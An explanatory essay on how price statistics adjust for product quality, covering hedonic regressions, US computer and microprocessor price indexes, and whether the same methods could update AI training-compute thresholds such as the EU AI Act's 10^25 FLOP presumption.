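# Hedonic quality adjustment in price statistics as a model for capability-adjusted compute units

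## How price statistics handle better products, and why compute quotas face a similar problem

A compute quota limits the computing hardware or operations that a state or firm may hold or use. In artificial intelligence, the usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training an AI model takes vast numbers of these operations. As long as the training method stays the same, more operations generally produce a more capable model, so a limit on computing also roughly limits capability.

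But a fixed compute cap permits more capable models as training methods improve. Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP on any single training run. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so the cap allows roughly a thousand such chips to run at that speed for a year. Suppose developers then find a way to train the same model with half the operations (an invented figure). The best model anyone can train under the cap is now one that would have needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP before the discovery.

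Suppose a shop sold a computer for $1,000 last year and sells one that is twice as fast for $1,000 this year. The price is the same, but computing has become cheaper. Statistical agencies account for this through quality adjustment, which splits a price difference into the part that pays for a better product and the part that is a true change in price. Hedonic adjustment uses regression to make this split. A regulator with a compute cap would have to make a similar split between the number of operations and what each operation yields.

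### Matched models and the products they miss

A price index tracks the price of a set of goods over time, relative to a base period usually set to 100. *Measurement Issues in Consumer Price Indexes* (Matsumoto and Stockburger, 2025) describes how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) builds its consumer price index. Field staff choose specific items in specific shops and return repeatedly to record their prices. For most goods, the BLS replaces part of the sample every six months, replacing the whole sample over four years.

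The simplest way to keep quality differences out of a price comparison is to compare only identical products. A matched-model index uses only products on sale in both periods, so a new product counts from its second period. Moulton (2001), in *The Expanding Role of Hedonic Methods in the Official Statistics*, notes that the method is attractive to an agency because it requires accurate descriptions of each model but no theory of how a computer's speed or memory relates to its price.

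The weakness appears when a new product enters the index. It has no earlier price to compare against, so if it offers much more for the money than the products around it, the index never captures that gain. The IMF's manual on producer prices says the index is biased if the relative prices of new goods move differently from those of existing ones. Adding new goods late causes a related error, which Matsumoto and Stockburger call "new introduction bias", a term from the economist Jack Triplett. They point out that the direction of this bias depends on how the new product's price changes before it is added.

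Sellers often change their prices when they change the product, so an agency that treats the new version as a different, non-comparable good often discards the observation in which the price moved. *Quality Adjustment in the BLS Price Programs* (Sawyer, Schneider and Watkins, 2021) reports how BLS staff handled replacement items in the 2020 consumer price index. On average across five groups of goods and services, they compared a third of replacements directly with the old item, adjusted a fifth for quality, and treated the remaining 47 percent as non-comparable.

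### Hedonic regression

A hedonic regression is a regression of product prices on measured characteristics, which an agency uses to estimate what a difference in quality is worth. The usual form has the logarithm of price on the left:

ln(price) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a characteristic, such as processor speed or the presence of a feature, and each b is roughly the proportional change in price that goes with one more unit of that characteristic.

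The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI* gives a simplified example using shirts. Long sleeves have a coefficient of 0.15, and pure cotton has a coefficient of 0.25. A shop stops selling a $20 short-sleeved shirt made of mixed fabric, and the nearest replacement is a $30 long-sleeved cotton shirt. The analyst multiplies the old price by e^(0.15 + 0.25) to estimate what the better shirt would have cost in the earlier period. The result is $29.84, so only 16 cents of the $10 difference counts as a price increase. In another example on the same page, a $1,250 plasma television replaces a $250 cathode-ray tube television, and the quality adjustment turns a 400 percent price increase into a 7.1 percent decrease.

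Sometimes the adjustment only reduces a price rise. In an example from Sawyer and colleagues, a lined formal dress at $250 replaces an unlined casual one at $125, and a rise of 12 percent remains after adjustment. Instead of using a regression, agencies can ask the producer what the new features cost to make and subtract that amount plus a markup, as the BLS does for cars.

Moulton traces the hedonic method to work by Waugh in 1928 and Court in 1939, and its place in official statistics to a 1961 article by Zvi Griliches in the report of a committee reviewing US price statistics. Griliches claimed little originality, but Triplett, then chief economist at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, credited the article with starting the entire modern literature. The US Census Bureau became the first official user in 1968, when it applied the method to new single-family houses. It did so mainly because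 hardly any two new houses are alike, which left almost no matching houses to compare, rather than because of technical progress.

The time-dummy hedonic index is the most useful variant for a quota. The analyst pools prices from several periods into one regression and adds a separate term for each period after the first. The product characteristics in the regression account for differences in quality, so the coefficient on a period's term gives the price change at constant quality. In an illustration for processors by Sawyer and colleagues, the coefficient on the second period is −0.02, which means a price change of e^(−0.02) − 1, or −1.98 percent.

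### Two computers, two years

All the numbers in this example are invented. A market has two computers on sale each year, a small one and a large one. In year 2, the maker of the large one releases a new version that is twice as fast as the old one and sells at the same price.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small computer | speed 1, $1,000 | speed 1, $1,000 |
| Large computer | speed 2, $2,000 | speed 4, $2,000 (new version) |

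The matched-model index stays at 100 because only the small computer is on sale unchanged in both years, and its price is the same.

For the time-dummy result, use logarithms to base 2, so that one unit of log speed is one doubling, and express prices in thousands of dollars. The four log prices are then 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the four log speeds are 0, 1, 0 and 2. Least squares gives

log₂(price) = 0.2 − 0.3 × (year 2) + 0.6 × log₂(speed)

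The coefficient of 0.6 means that a doubling of speed goes with a price 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as high. The coefficient of −0.3 means that prices at constant quality are 2^(−0.3) = 0.81 times their year 1 level. The index therefore falls from 100 to 81, whereas the matched-model index showed no fall.

The 19 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that speed is worth the same in both years. In year 1, a buyer who moved from the small machine to the large one got one doubling of speed for twice the money. In year 2, the same step up in price bought two doublings, so each doubling cost only about 41 percent more. Because the regression has a single coefficient for speed in both years, it gives a compromise estimate of 52 percent, and the period term accounts for the rest. The assumption becomes hard to defend over a long stretch of fast change. Agencies limit the problem by running the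 regression over short spans and chaining the results.

The matched-model index is not always this far off. Suppose the new large machine had forced the maker of the small one to cut its price to $500. Both methods would then report a 50 percent fall, because the old machine's price would reflect the new machine's better value. Moulton cites research at the Federal Reserve in which matched-model indexes with up-to-date quantity weights captured all of the quality change in computers and semiconductors. The two methods differ when old products keep their prices until they leave the market.

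Four observations and three coefficients are only enough to show the arithmetic. The BLS wants at least 100 observations for a hedonic model in the consumer price index, and it re-estimates its models about every two years. Matsumoto and Stockburger warn that a badly specified regression can be worse than no adjustment.

### From a price to a quantity

A quota limits a quantity, so a price index alone is not directly useful for setting one. Dividing spending by a quality-adjusted price index, however, gives a constant-quality quantity. National accountants use this calculation to convert firms' spending on computers into a volume of computing.

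Suppose customers buy one of each machine in each year, spending $3,000 both times. Dividing year 2's spending by the time-dummy index gives $3,693 at year 1 prices, a rise of 23 percent. The number of machines has not changed, so the whole rise comes from higher quality per machine. Dividing by the matched-model index instead shows no growth.

If both prices halve in a third year and the machines stay the same, the price index also halves, from 81 to 41. Spending on one of each drops to $1,500, but the quantity remains $3,693 because only prices have changed. A regulator who tightened a quota in step with the price index would have halved everyone's allowance because prices fell.

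The total speed of the two machines rose by 67 percent, from 3 to 5, but the constant-quality quantity rose by 23 percent. This is because the regression weights speed by what buyers paid for it, and in this market prices rose less than proportionately with speed. That is right for a measure of economic output, but it may well be wrong for a limit on what machines can do.

### Hardware and algorithms

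A capability-adjusted compute unit counts physical compute multiplied by an index of how much capability that compute yields, relative to a base year. The index does the job of the 1.23 in the example, except that it has to come from measurements of AI models instead of from prices. Starting from a count of chips, the adjustment has two parts:

adjusted compute = chips × operations per chip × capability per operation

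The second factor is hardware, since newer chips perform more operations in the same time. The third is algorithms, broadly defined to include any improvement in method or data that gets more capability out of each operation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that since the base year operations per chip have doubled and capability per operation has tripled.

| Quota written in | Limit on paper | Hardware factor | Algorithm factor | Worth in base-year terms | Limit that would restore the base-year level |
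|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 chips for a year | 2 | 3 | 6,000 chips | about 167 chips |
| Operations | 10^25 FLOP | already in the count | 3 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A quota measured in chips needs both corrections. It also needs a time period, since a fixed set of chips can perform any number of operations if it runs for long enough. A quota measured in operations mainly needs the algorithm factor, because a faster chip uses up the allowance sooner.

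"Mainly" is a fair word because operations differ. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, and chips can do more operations a second on shorter, less precise numbers. Heim and Koessler deliberately leave open which kinds of operation should count, and note that there is no standard method for measuring a model's training compute. If the counting rule ignores precision, part of the hardware problem remains.

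The algorithm factor is harder to measure, and it can change suddenly. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, one of these techniques, usually took about 1 percent of the main run's compute in the cases they knew of in 2024. A count of operations would barely reflect such an improvement.

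They consider effective compute, the compute a fixed reference algorithm would need to match a newer one, a better proxy for risk than raw training compute. They still prefer the raw figure as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it without learning trade secrets. Any capability-adjusted unit loses some of these advantages, and the case for one depends on how quickly the raw figure becomes outdated.

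### A law that asks for the adjustment

The European Union's AI Act already requires a compute figure to be kept up to date. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This figure is a threshold, not a quota, so a developer may exceed it but must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

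Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of the developments it should respond to. It contains no formula, index or timetable. The mention of hardware is a little odd given the split above, because better chips make 10^25 operations cheaper without changing what those operations can produce. The lower cost changes how many firms reach the threshold, which is more a matter of regulatory burden than of capability.

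The direction of the adjustment is also unclear. If the aim is to hold capability constant, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a different aim, that the threshold should continue to single out the most advanced models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, is consistent with this aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Under this aim, the threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. Heim and Koessler, whose figures run to 2024, put that growth at about four times a year. After one year, using the hypothetical halving from the start of this section, the first aim would give a threshold of 5 × 10^24 and the second 4 × 10^25, eight times as high.

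Price statisticians settle this kind of question before they choose a formula. Matsumoto and Stockburger begin with the conceptual target, which may be the cost of a fixed basket of goods or of a fixed standard of living, and judge methods against it. In Brussels, people have argued about the target and the number together. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher bar to ease the burden on their own firms. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

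## Computers in United States price indexes since 1985

Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiled the US national accounts as if the prices of business computers had not changed since 1952. A million dollars spent on computers in 1984 therefore counted as the same volume of equipment as a million dollars spent in 1969. Yet Gregory Chow had already estimated in a 1967 paper that the quality-adjusted price of mainframes, the large central computers of the day, fell 21 percent a year from 1960 to 1965 (cited in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hedonic Models in the Producer Price Index*, 2011).

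### An index built with IBM

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) replaced the assumption in its 1985 revision of the accounts with a hedonic index based mainly on research by IBM. IBM had offered its results after the BEA circulated a preliminary account of its own work on computer prices. Rosanne Cole and five IBM colleagues (1986) described the research in the January issue of the BEA's *Survey of Current Business*. In the March issue, David Cartwright (1986) of the BEA explained how the bureau used it.

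The IBM group studied individual pieces of equipment rather than whole systems because most customers bought equipment that way and because the features of a single piece are easier to measure.

| Equipment | Sample, 1972 to 1984 | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 67 models, 4 makers | speed, main memory |
| Disk drives | 30 models, 10 vendors | capacity, speed of data transfer |
| Printers | 480 models, 126 vendors | speed, resolution, number of fonts |
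| Displays | 772 models, 115 vendors | characters on screen, resolution, colors, function keys |

Processor speed gave the most trouble. The usual rating was MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, but two machines may need different numbers of instructions to do the same job. The group therefore used a rating that corrects for this:

equivalent MIPS = MIPS × (instructions the reference machine needs ÷ instructions this machine needs)

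Suppose a reference machine runs at 10 MIPS and finishes a set of typical jobs in 1 billion instructions. Another machine runs at 15 MIPS but needs 2 billion instructions for the same jobs. Its equivalent rating is 15 × ½ = 7.5 MIPS, so it is slower than the reference machine despite its higher MIPS figure. The correction is reliable only if the jobs are representative, and Cole and colleagues acknowledge that a truly representative set is hard to define. Consistent ratings were publicly available only for IBM and IBM-compatible machines, so the processor sample includes just four makers.

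A raw count of operations was not a useful measure of a computer's quality until a benchmark converted it into a measure of work done. A compute quota presents a similar difficulty.

The processor regression uses logarithms of both price and characteristics. Its coefficients are 0.78 for speed and 0.22 for memory, so doubling speed is associated with a price about 72 percent higher, and doubling memory with a price about 16 percent higher. A processor with twice the speed and twice the memory costs about twice as much.

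The group also added terms for the generation of memory chip inside each processor, because new and old technology sold side by side at different quality-adjusted prices. In 1979, manufacturers introduced processors with 64-kilobit memory chips. After adjustment for speed and memory capacity, these cost about 10 percent of what the best processors had cost in 1972, while processors with older chips still cost 24 to 33 percent. The older processors became cheaper or left the market, and by 1984 the generations still on sale had the same adjusted price.

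A matched-model index misses much of the fall in quality-adjusted prices. From 1972 to 1984, the matched-model index for processors fell 8.5 percent a year, while three hedonic indexes built from the same data fell between 17.6 and 19.2 percent a year. Over the whole period, the matched-model index fell by two thirds and the hedonic indexes by about nine tenths.

The BEA chose the hedonic version that IBM called the composite index. It uses actual prices for models sold in both the current year and the base year, 1982. For models not sold in 1982, the regression estimates what they would have cost that year. Cartwright's reason was that comparing the same model across years holds every feature constant, including unmeasured ones, while the regression captures the price change that comes with new models.

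The BEA's resulting index for all computer equipment, with 1982 as 100, fell from 617.3 in 1969 to 68.5 in 1984, or almost 14 percent a year. At 1982 prices, a million dollars spent in 1969 now counted as about $162,000 of computers, and a million spent in 1984 as about $1.46 million. The old assumption had counted the two amounts as equal. The effect on measured GDP also depends on how the accounts weight computers against everything else.

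The samples covered types of equipment that made up only about 44 percent of the value of computer shipments in 1984. They excluded personal computers, small processors and small disk drives, which made up about another 30 percent. The prices were list prices, although discounts were common in the industry.

IBM was measuring mostly its own processors, so the most useful check is the one the BEA ran on a separate sample of 187 models from 17 manufacturers. The coefficient for speed was 0.76, almost the same as IBM's, but the coefficient for memory was 0.12, compared with IBM's 0.22. Cartwright considered the results similar, which is fair for speed but somewhat overstates the agreement on memory.

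### Cost to make or value to use

The new index revived an old dispute over how to measure the quantity of computers. Edward Denison, an economist known for his work on the sources of growth, held that statisticians should measure a capital good by what it costs to produce. On this view, if engineers double the work a machine can do at no extra cost, the country has no more capital than before. The gain should appear as higher productivity in the firms that use the machine. Denison objected to the BEA's computer index because it recorded such gains as additional computers.

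Triplett had already set out the case for the hedonic approach in the January 1986 *Survey*. He argued that a properly chosen characteristic, such as memory, both takes resources to produce and is useful to the buyer. In a competitive market, the price of a little more memory is proportional to both its cost to the maker and its value to the user, so the regression coefficient measures the two together.

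Triplett also described cases where a characteristic's cost differs from its value to the user. A legally required smog-control device adds to the cost of a car but provides no transport to the driver. Where a few sellers dominate a market, they may set prices by what buyers will pay, and the coefficient then reflects value to the user but not cost. In other cases the coefficient reflects neither. One study of refrigerators found that the number of ice-cube trays was among the best predictors of price, and the implied value of a tray was far higher than its shop price, because the trays tended to come with better refrigerators.

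I​n my reading of the dispute, much turns on which year's cost one means.

 

In the IBM estimates, the price of a megabyte of main memory fell from about $501,000 in 1972 to $25,000 in 1984. If those prices roughly follow costs, an extra megabyte adds $501,000 of quality to a machine at 1972 costs and $25,000 at 1984 costs. A statistician can therefore accept Denison's production-cost standard and still record an enormous rise in the quantity of computers by valuing the improvement at what it would have cost with base-year technology. Using the cost at the time of the change gives a much smaller rise.

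A FLOP count resembles the production-cost standard because operations are a resource used to make a model, while a capability measure resembles the user-value standard. A better algorithm lowers the FLOP needed to make a given model without reducing the model's usefulness or danger. Early studies of car prices used weight as a proxy for the features buyers wanted, and Triplett warned that such a proxy becomes misleading whenever its relation to those features changes. FLOP has the same problem as a proxy for capability, because better algorithms change the relation between the two.

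The US producer price index, which tracks the prices that producers receive, values quality changes by their production cost. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the example of a producer that replaces a plain steel nail priced at $1.25 with a galvanized one priced at $2.00, and reports that galvanizing adds 50 cents to the cost of making the nail. The agency subtracts the 50 cents from the new price, so the measured price increase is 20 percent instead of 60 percent.

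A consumer price index that aims to measure the cost of a given standard of living should, in principle, value quality changes by their worth to the buyer. In practice, the consumer and producer indexes are not fully separate, because the consumer index takes its figures for new car features from the producer index, as Liegey (2002) notes in *Hedonic Quality Adjustments in the U.S. CPI*.

### Removing $53.95 from the price of a computer

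The BLS still left computers out of its official producer prices after the BEA began adjusting computer prices for quality. In 1987 the BLS started a pilot study, which *An experimental price index for the computer industry* (Sinclair and Catron 1990) describes as a test of several quality-adjustment methods under working conditions. The computer indexes became operational in December 1990.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics preferred to ask producers what an improvement cost them, but computer makers often could not say, so in those cases it used a regression. *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index* gives an example from June 1999, based on 685 desktop computers advertised on manufacturers' websites. Unlike the time-dummy method, this regression covers a single period and does not itself produce an index. As in the shirt example, analysts use the coefficients to correct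 reported prices, but here each coefficient is a dollar amount.

In the example, a producer reports a desktop at $1,500 in one month and again at $1,500 in the next. The only change is that memory has gone from 32 to 64 megabytes. The adjustment takes three steps:

1. Find the value of a megabyte in the regression, which is $1.686.
2. Multiply by the 32 additional megabytes, which gives $53.95.
3. Subtract this from the new price and compare the result with the old one: ($1,500 − $53.95) ÷ $1,500 = 0.964.

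The index therefore records a price fall of 3.6 percent. A direct comparison would have shown no change. If several features had changed at once, the analyst would have subtracted their combined value.

The $53.95 is a market value used in place of a production cost. It includes any margin the maker earns on memory, so it meets the producer index's standard only to the extent that the market is competitive in the way Triplett describes.

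The values also go out of date quickly. In the 2011 version of the example, memory is worth $25.77 a gigabyte, so the quality adjustment for an upgrade from 2.5 to 4 gigabytes subtracts $38.66 from the price of a $1,000 computer. At the 1999 value per megabyte, the same upgrade would have been worth about $2,590, more than twice the price of the computer. A capability index written into a quota and never updated could develop similarly large errors if algorithms improve nearly as fast as memory prices fell.

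### The consumer index from 1998 to 2003

The BLS began publishing a consumer price index for personal computers and peripheral equipment in January 1998 and applied hedonic adjustments from the start, using regressions from the producer price index. Liegey reports that the adjustments lowered the index's growth by 6.5 percentage points a year over the period in 1998 that the agency studied. The corresponding effect for televisions was about 0.1 percent a year.

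According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an analyst needed about two weeks to collect and check the data for one desktop regression and two more to test and analyze it, so the agency could update the desktop data only once a quarter. A desktop model in the producer index lasted only about three months before some part of it changed. Manufacturers might therefore have replaced a component by the time analysts had estimated its value.

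A new processor chip was harder still. At first, few computers contain it, and those that do often have more memory and a larger disk as well, so a regression cannot easily separate the chip's effect on price from theirs. Liegey describes a workaround the staff called "bridge regressions". They pooled computers with the old and new chips and dropped many of the other features from the equation to focus on the difference between chips. The risk is that the regression then attributes the value of the dropped features to the chip.

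Despite this effort, the consumer index never used the adjustments for chip speed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How BLS Measures Price Change for Personal Computers and Peripheral Equipment* states that the agency considered them unreliable, but doesn't give a reason. The agency's article on producer prices suggests one. Buyers judged chips by clock speed, the number of cycles per second, but newer designs did more work in each cycle, so two chips with the same clock speed could perform very differently. In the June 1999 regression, one more megahertz was worth $3.53, while a Celeron, Intel's cheaper line, was worth $278 less than a Pentium II at the same clock speed, a gap equal to about 79 megahertz. Because clock speed needs such a large correction between two chips of the same year, it is a poor measure of the difference between generations.

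For almost six years, the official consumer price index adjusted computer prices for memory, disks and other parts but not for processor speed, arguably the most important feature. The BLS had hundreds of prices and published specifications to work with, while an AI regulator would have fewer models to compare and less agreement about what to measure.

### Attribute cost adjustment

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) stopped using hedonic adjustment for personal computers in the consumer price index in September 2003. Although the BLS described the method as successful and worthwhile, component prices were changing too fast to keep the regressions current. Its replacement, attribute cost adjustment, values each component at a price found online. For desktops, the BLS kept a database of seven component categories with 250 to 300 values, updated monthly. The prices came from websites, including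 sites that compile prices, and from what component makers charged computer builders.

Suppose a shop replaces an $800 desktop with another at the same price that has a larger disk and more memory. If the larger disk sells for $20 more than the old one and the extra memory sells for $30, the analyst treats $50 of the new price as payment for higher quality. (This invented example leaves out any retail markup.) This adjustment requires no regression or sample of several hundred computers. A new component can enter the database as soon as someone sells it separately.

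The agency had also stopped waiting for old computers to disappear from shops before replacing them in its sample. From January 2000, it sorted computers into high-end, mainstream and economy levels and updated each level's specification every six months. Price collectors then switched to a machine that met the new specification, even if the old one was still on sale. This kept the sample current but created more quality differences to adjust for, which made a quick adjustment method more valuable.

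Attribute cost adjustment moves the consumer index toward production cost, because what a component maker charges a computer builder is part of the builder's cost. The method also depends on components being sold separately. Memory has a price per gigabyte, but an improvement in a training algorithm usually has no price, because the developer keeps it or publishes it for free. The algorithm factor in a compute quota therefore can't be set from a list of component prices.

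### Current practice

The three BLS price programs now use different sources to value an improved feature. The table lists each program's method as the agency described it.

| Index | First source of value | If that is unavailable | Description from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer prices | producer's estimate of the extra cost | hedonic regression for computers | 2011 |
| Import and export prices | reporting firm's estimate | hedonic regression, updated yearly | 2022 |
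| Consumer prices | online prices of components, updated monthly | not stated | 2008 |

The consumer entry is the oldest, and the agency may have changed its method since. The trade indexes are the clearest evidence that hedonic adjustment of computers continued after the agency removed it from the consumer index. In a 2022 example from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an exported desktop stays at $1,199 while its memory rises from 6 to 8 gigabytes. The regression values each gigabyte at $14.74, so the analyst subtracts $29.48 from the new price and records a fall of about 2.5 percent. When export computer prices come from public data, no reporting firm can supply costs, so the agency uses the regression directly.

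## Microprocessors: how the choice of quality measure changes the answer

The US producer price index for microprocessors fell by an average of 38.14 percent a year from 2000 to 2009 and by only 4.21 percent a year from 2010 to 2014. Microprocessors kept improving throughout. But the index used matched models, comparing each chip's price with the same chip's earlier price, and Intel, the dominant maker, had mostly stopped cutting the price of an old chip when a better one arrived.

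The size of the slowdown depends partly on which years go into each average. *A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, a preliminary BLS paper by Sawyer and So (2017), reports price declines of 33.66 percent a year for 2000 to 2009 and 6.28 percent a year since 2009. The figures in the first paragraph come from the version they published in December 2018. The index dropped 14 percent during 2009 alone, so an average that includes that year shows a faster decline than one that starts in 2010.

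### Static pricing

*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) tracked Intel's list prices for desktop chips. Within four quarters of introduction, Intel cut the price of every chip from 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those from 2010 to 2012.

By the end of the 2010s, price cuts had almost disappeared. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, compared Intel's price lists from one quarter to the next. In 11 of the 15 comparisons from early 2016 to the end of 2019, no continuing chip changed price. They call this static pricing, meaning that prices change almost only when products enter or leave the market.

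Intel launched the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the faster i5-7400, also at $182. As with the large computer in the earlier example, a matched-model index records no change when one chip replaces the other (price indexes for AI services have the same problem). Repeated improvements like this one raised the average score on PassMark, a test of processor performance, from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019 among Intel chips costing between $200 and $299.

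The matched-model method worked while Intel still cut the prices of old chips. From 2000 to 2004, the official index fell faster than the hedonic indexes that Byrne and his coauthors estimated.

Outsiders can't tell why list prices froze. Byrne and colleagues suggest that Intel may have decided to earn more from older chips, or that it kept cutting prices privately for large customers without changing the list. They cite a report that Intel's rebates to Dell totaled $4.3 billion between 2003 and 2007. Sawyer and So cite the economist Kenneth Flamm, who found no break after 2006 in the relation between Intel's list prices and retail prices. But retail sales are only about a fifth of Intel's volume, so his finding is weak evidence of what Dell paid.

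### A hedonic index with one benchmark

Byrne and colleagues estimated a time-dummy regression for each pair of adjacent years from 2000 to 2013, then chained the results. Their preferred version has a single measure of quality:

ln(price) = a + δ × (second year) + b × ln(benchmark score) + error

The score comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that times computers on set tasks, such as speech recognition. SPEC publishes a "speed" score for one task at a time and a "rate" score for many tasks at once. The preferred index uses the speed score.

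It also uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. If Intel gave growing discounts on older chips, their list prices were higher than what buyers paid. If buyers did pay list price, few would have bought the older chips, but without sales data the regression counts every price equally. Dropping the later prices reduces the error in both cases.

The table gives the average annual percentage change in their hedonic indexes and in the official index. The characteristics include clock speed, the number of cores (separate processors on one chip), memory on the chip and power use.

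| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, early prices (preferred) | −42 | −46 | −42 |
| Benchmark, all prices | −40 | −42 | −27 |
| Characteristics, early prices | −41 | −18 | −14 |
| Characteristics, all prices | −41 | −25 | −12 |
| Official producer index | −48 | −26 | −6 |

The four hedonic indexes are almost identical until 2004. After that, heat kept Intel from raising clock speeds much further, so it improved performance by adding cores and redesigning them. The SPEC rate score still rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Yet the regression on characteristics implies that chip quality did not improve between 2010 and 2013.

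Byrne and colleagues argue that anyone who believes that result must accept either that the industry's standard benchmark was badly wrong or that buyers placed very little value on performance. They favor benchmarks over core counts and clock speed because benchmarks measure what the user gets rather than what the maker puts in. Denison and Triplett had disagreed over a similar distinction, between production cost and user value.

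Another of their arguments is weaker than it looks because it relies on launch prices only for chips with a SPEC score, about half of the sample. They argue that the quality-adjusted price must have fallen faster than 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, because the average launch price of these chips fell at that rate while performance rose. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–2004 to $210 in 2010–2013, while that of the other chips fell only from $198 to $170.

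To check for bias, Byrne and his coauthors built separate matched-model indexes for chips with and without scores and found similar trends. This check is weak for the later years because static pricing flattens any matched-model index, regardless of changes in quality.

### The same chips in 512 regressions

A time-dummy regression has a property that shows where such disagreements come from. With one quality measure, the least-squares estimate of the time term is always

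δ = change in average log price − b × change in average log score

In the earlier example of two computers, prices did not change, average log speed rose by half a doubling, and b was 0.6, so the time term was 0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. Each additional quality measure adds another term to subtract. Analysts who use the same chips and prices have the same price term, so their indexes can differ only in how much quality change they subtract.

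Sawyer and So used Intel's public data to rebuild the index that Byrne and his coauthors preferred, then changed only the quality measures. The last column of the table shows what an index of 100 becomes after four years at each rate.

| Quality measures | Annual change | Years | 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC speed (one task) | −45.11% | 2009–2013 | 9 |
| SPEC rate (many tasks) | −29.92% | 2009–2013 | 24 |
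| Nine measures, including both scores | −8.77% | 2009–2013 | 69 |
| Average of 512 regressions | −14.35% | probably 2009–2013 | 54 |
| None (official index) | −6.6% | not stated | 76 |

The 512 regressions use every combination of the nine measures. The published article mentions six pairs of years for this test, but its results for the two single-benchmark models match those from the four pairs between 2009 and 2013. Byrne and his coauthors report 6 percent for the official index from 2009 to 2013, which is close to the 6.6 percent here.

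The results for single years differ even more. Between 2010 and 2011, quality-adjusted prices fell 66 percent according to the regression on SPEC speed and 10 percent according to the regression on nine measures.

The coefficient b is part of the explanation. In the speed regressions it is about 2.9, so a chip that scores 10 percent higher counts as 32 percent better (1.1^2.9 = 1.32). If it sells at the old price, its quality-adjusted price has fallen 24 percent. In the rate regressions b is about 1.65, so a 10 percent higher score at the old price lowers the quality-adjusted price by about 15 percent.

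Sawyer and So argue that the speed regression suffers from omitted-variable bias, which arises when a regression leaves out something that affects price and is related to a measure it includes. Three Intel chips illustrate the problem:

| Chip | Cores | SPEC speed | SPEC rate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i3-6100 | 2 | 73 | 132 | $117 |
| i7-4790K | 4 | 71 | 183 | $339 |
| i7-5960X | 8 | 72 | 328 | $999 |

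The speed score can't explain why the last chip costs more than eight times as much as the first. If faster chips also tend to have more cores, a regression on speed alone attributes the price of the extra cores to speed. It then applies this inflated value to every year-to-year gain in speed.

The fit of the regressions supports the criticism. Adjusted R², roughly the share of price variation that a regression explains, averages 0.65 with the speed score, 0.84 with the rate score and 0.96 with all nine measures. In every pair of years, a standard test rejects leaving out the other eight measures. The regression with the speed score alone shows the steepest fall in prices of all 512 regressions. A few show prices rising, by as much as 8 percent a year.

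Even so, the 14.35 percent average shouldn't be treated as the best estimate, because it gives equal weight to every combination, including regressions that are hard to defend, such as one that measures a chip's quality only by its power use.

How well a regression fits prices is also an incomplete test of its quality measure. Suppose that all the new chips in one year have a better internal design than the previous year's, but the same number of cores, clock speed and price. A regression on characteristics could explain prices perfectly in both years and still record no gain in quality. Only a benchmark could detect the improvement, as Byrne and his coauthors argue.

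Byrne and colleagues report that the rate score gives results "very similar" to the speed score, but in the replication the two results differ by 15 percentage points a year.

### Why speed can have a negative coefficient

In the regression with nine measures, the coefficient on SPEC speed is negative in all four pairs of years, between −1.4 and −2.4. Taken literally, this result means that a chip that is 10 percent faster on a single task, and otherwise the same, sells for 13 to 21 percent less. Buyers probably did not want slower chips.

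Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, explains why such a coefficient need not be a mistake. When each firm sells one product and sets its price in response to its rivals' prices,

price = marginal cost + (quantity sold ÷ sales lost per extra dollar of price)

The second term is the markup. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 chips and would lose 20 sales for each dollar it added to the price. Its markup is 1,000 ÷ 20 = $50. A rival then releases a similar chip, and the firm would now lose 40 sales per dollar. If it still sells 1,000 chips, the markup falls to $25. The price has dropped by $25 although the chip and its cost are the same. (These numbers are invented.)

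Hedonic coefficients therefore mix cost with markup. The markup depends on which rival products are on sale, what buyers want and who owns the competing firms. Pakes concludes that the coefficients have no obvious economic meaning and can have either sign. A desirable feature may have a negative coefficient if it is common among products that face the most competition.

Triplett's argument that a coefficient measures both cost and user value assumed a competitive market, and one firm dominates the market for desktop processors.

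Another, simpler cause may be the heavy overlap among the nine measures. Few chips differ in speed alone, so the estimated effect of speed depends on unusual chips, such as those that are fast on one task but no better on many.

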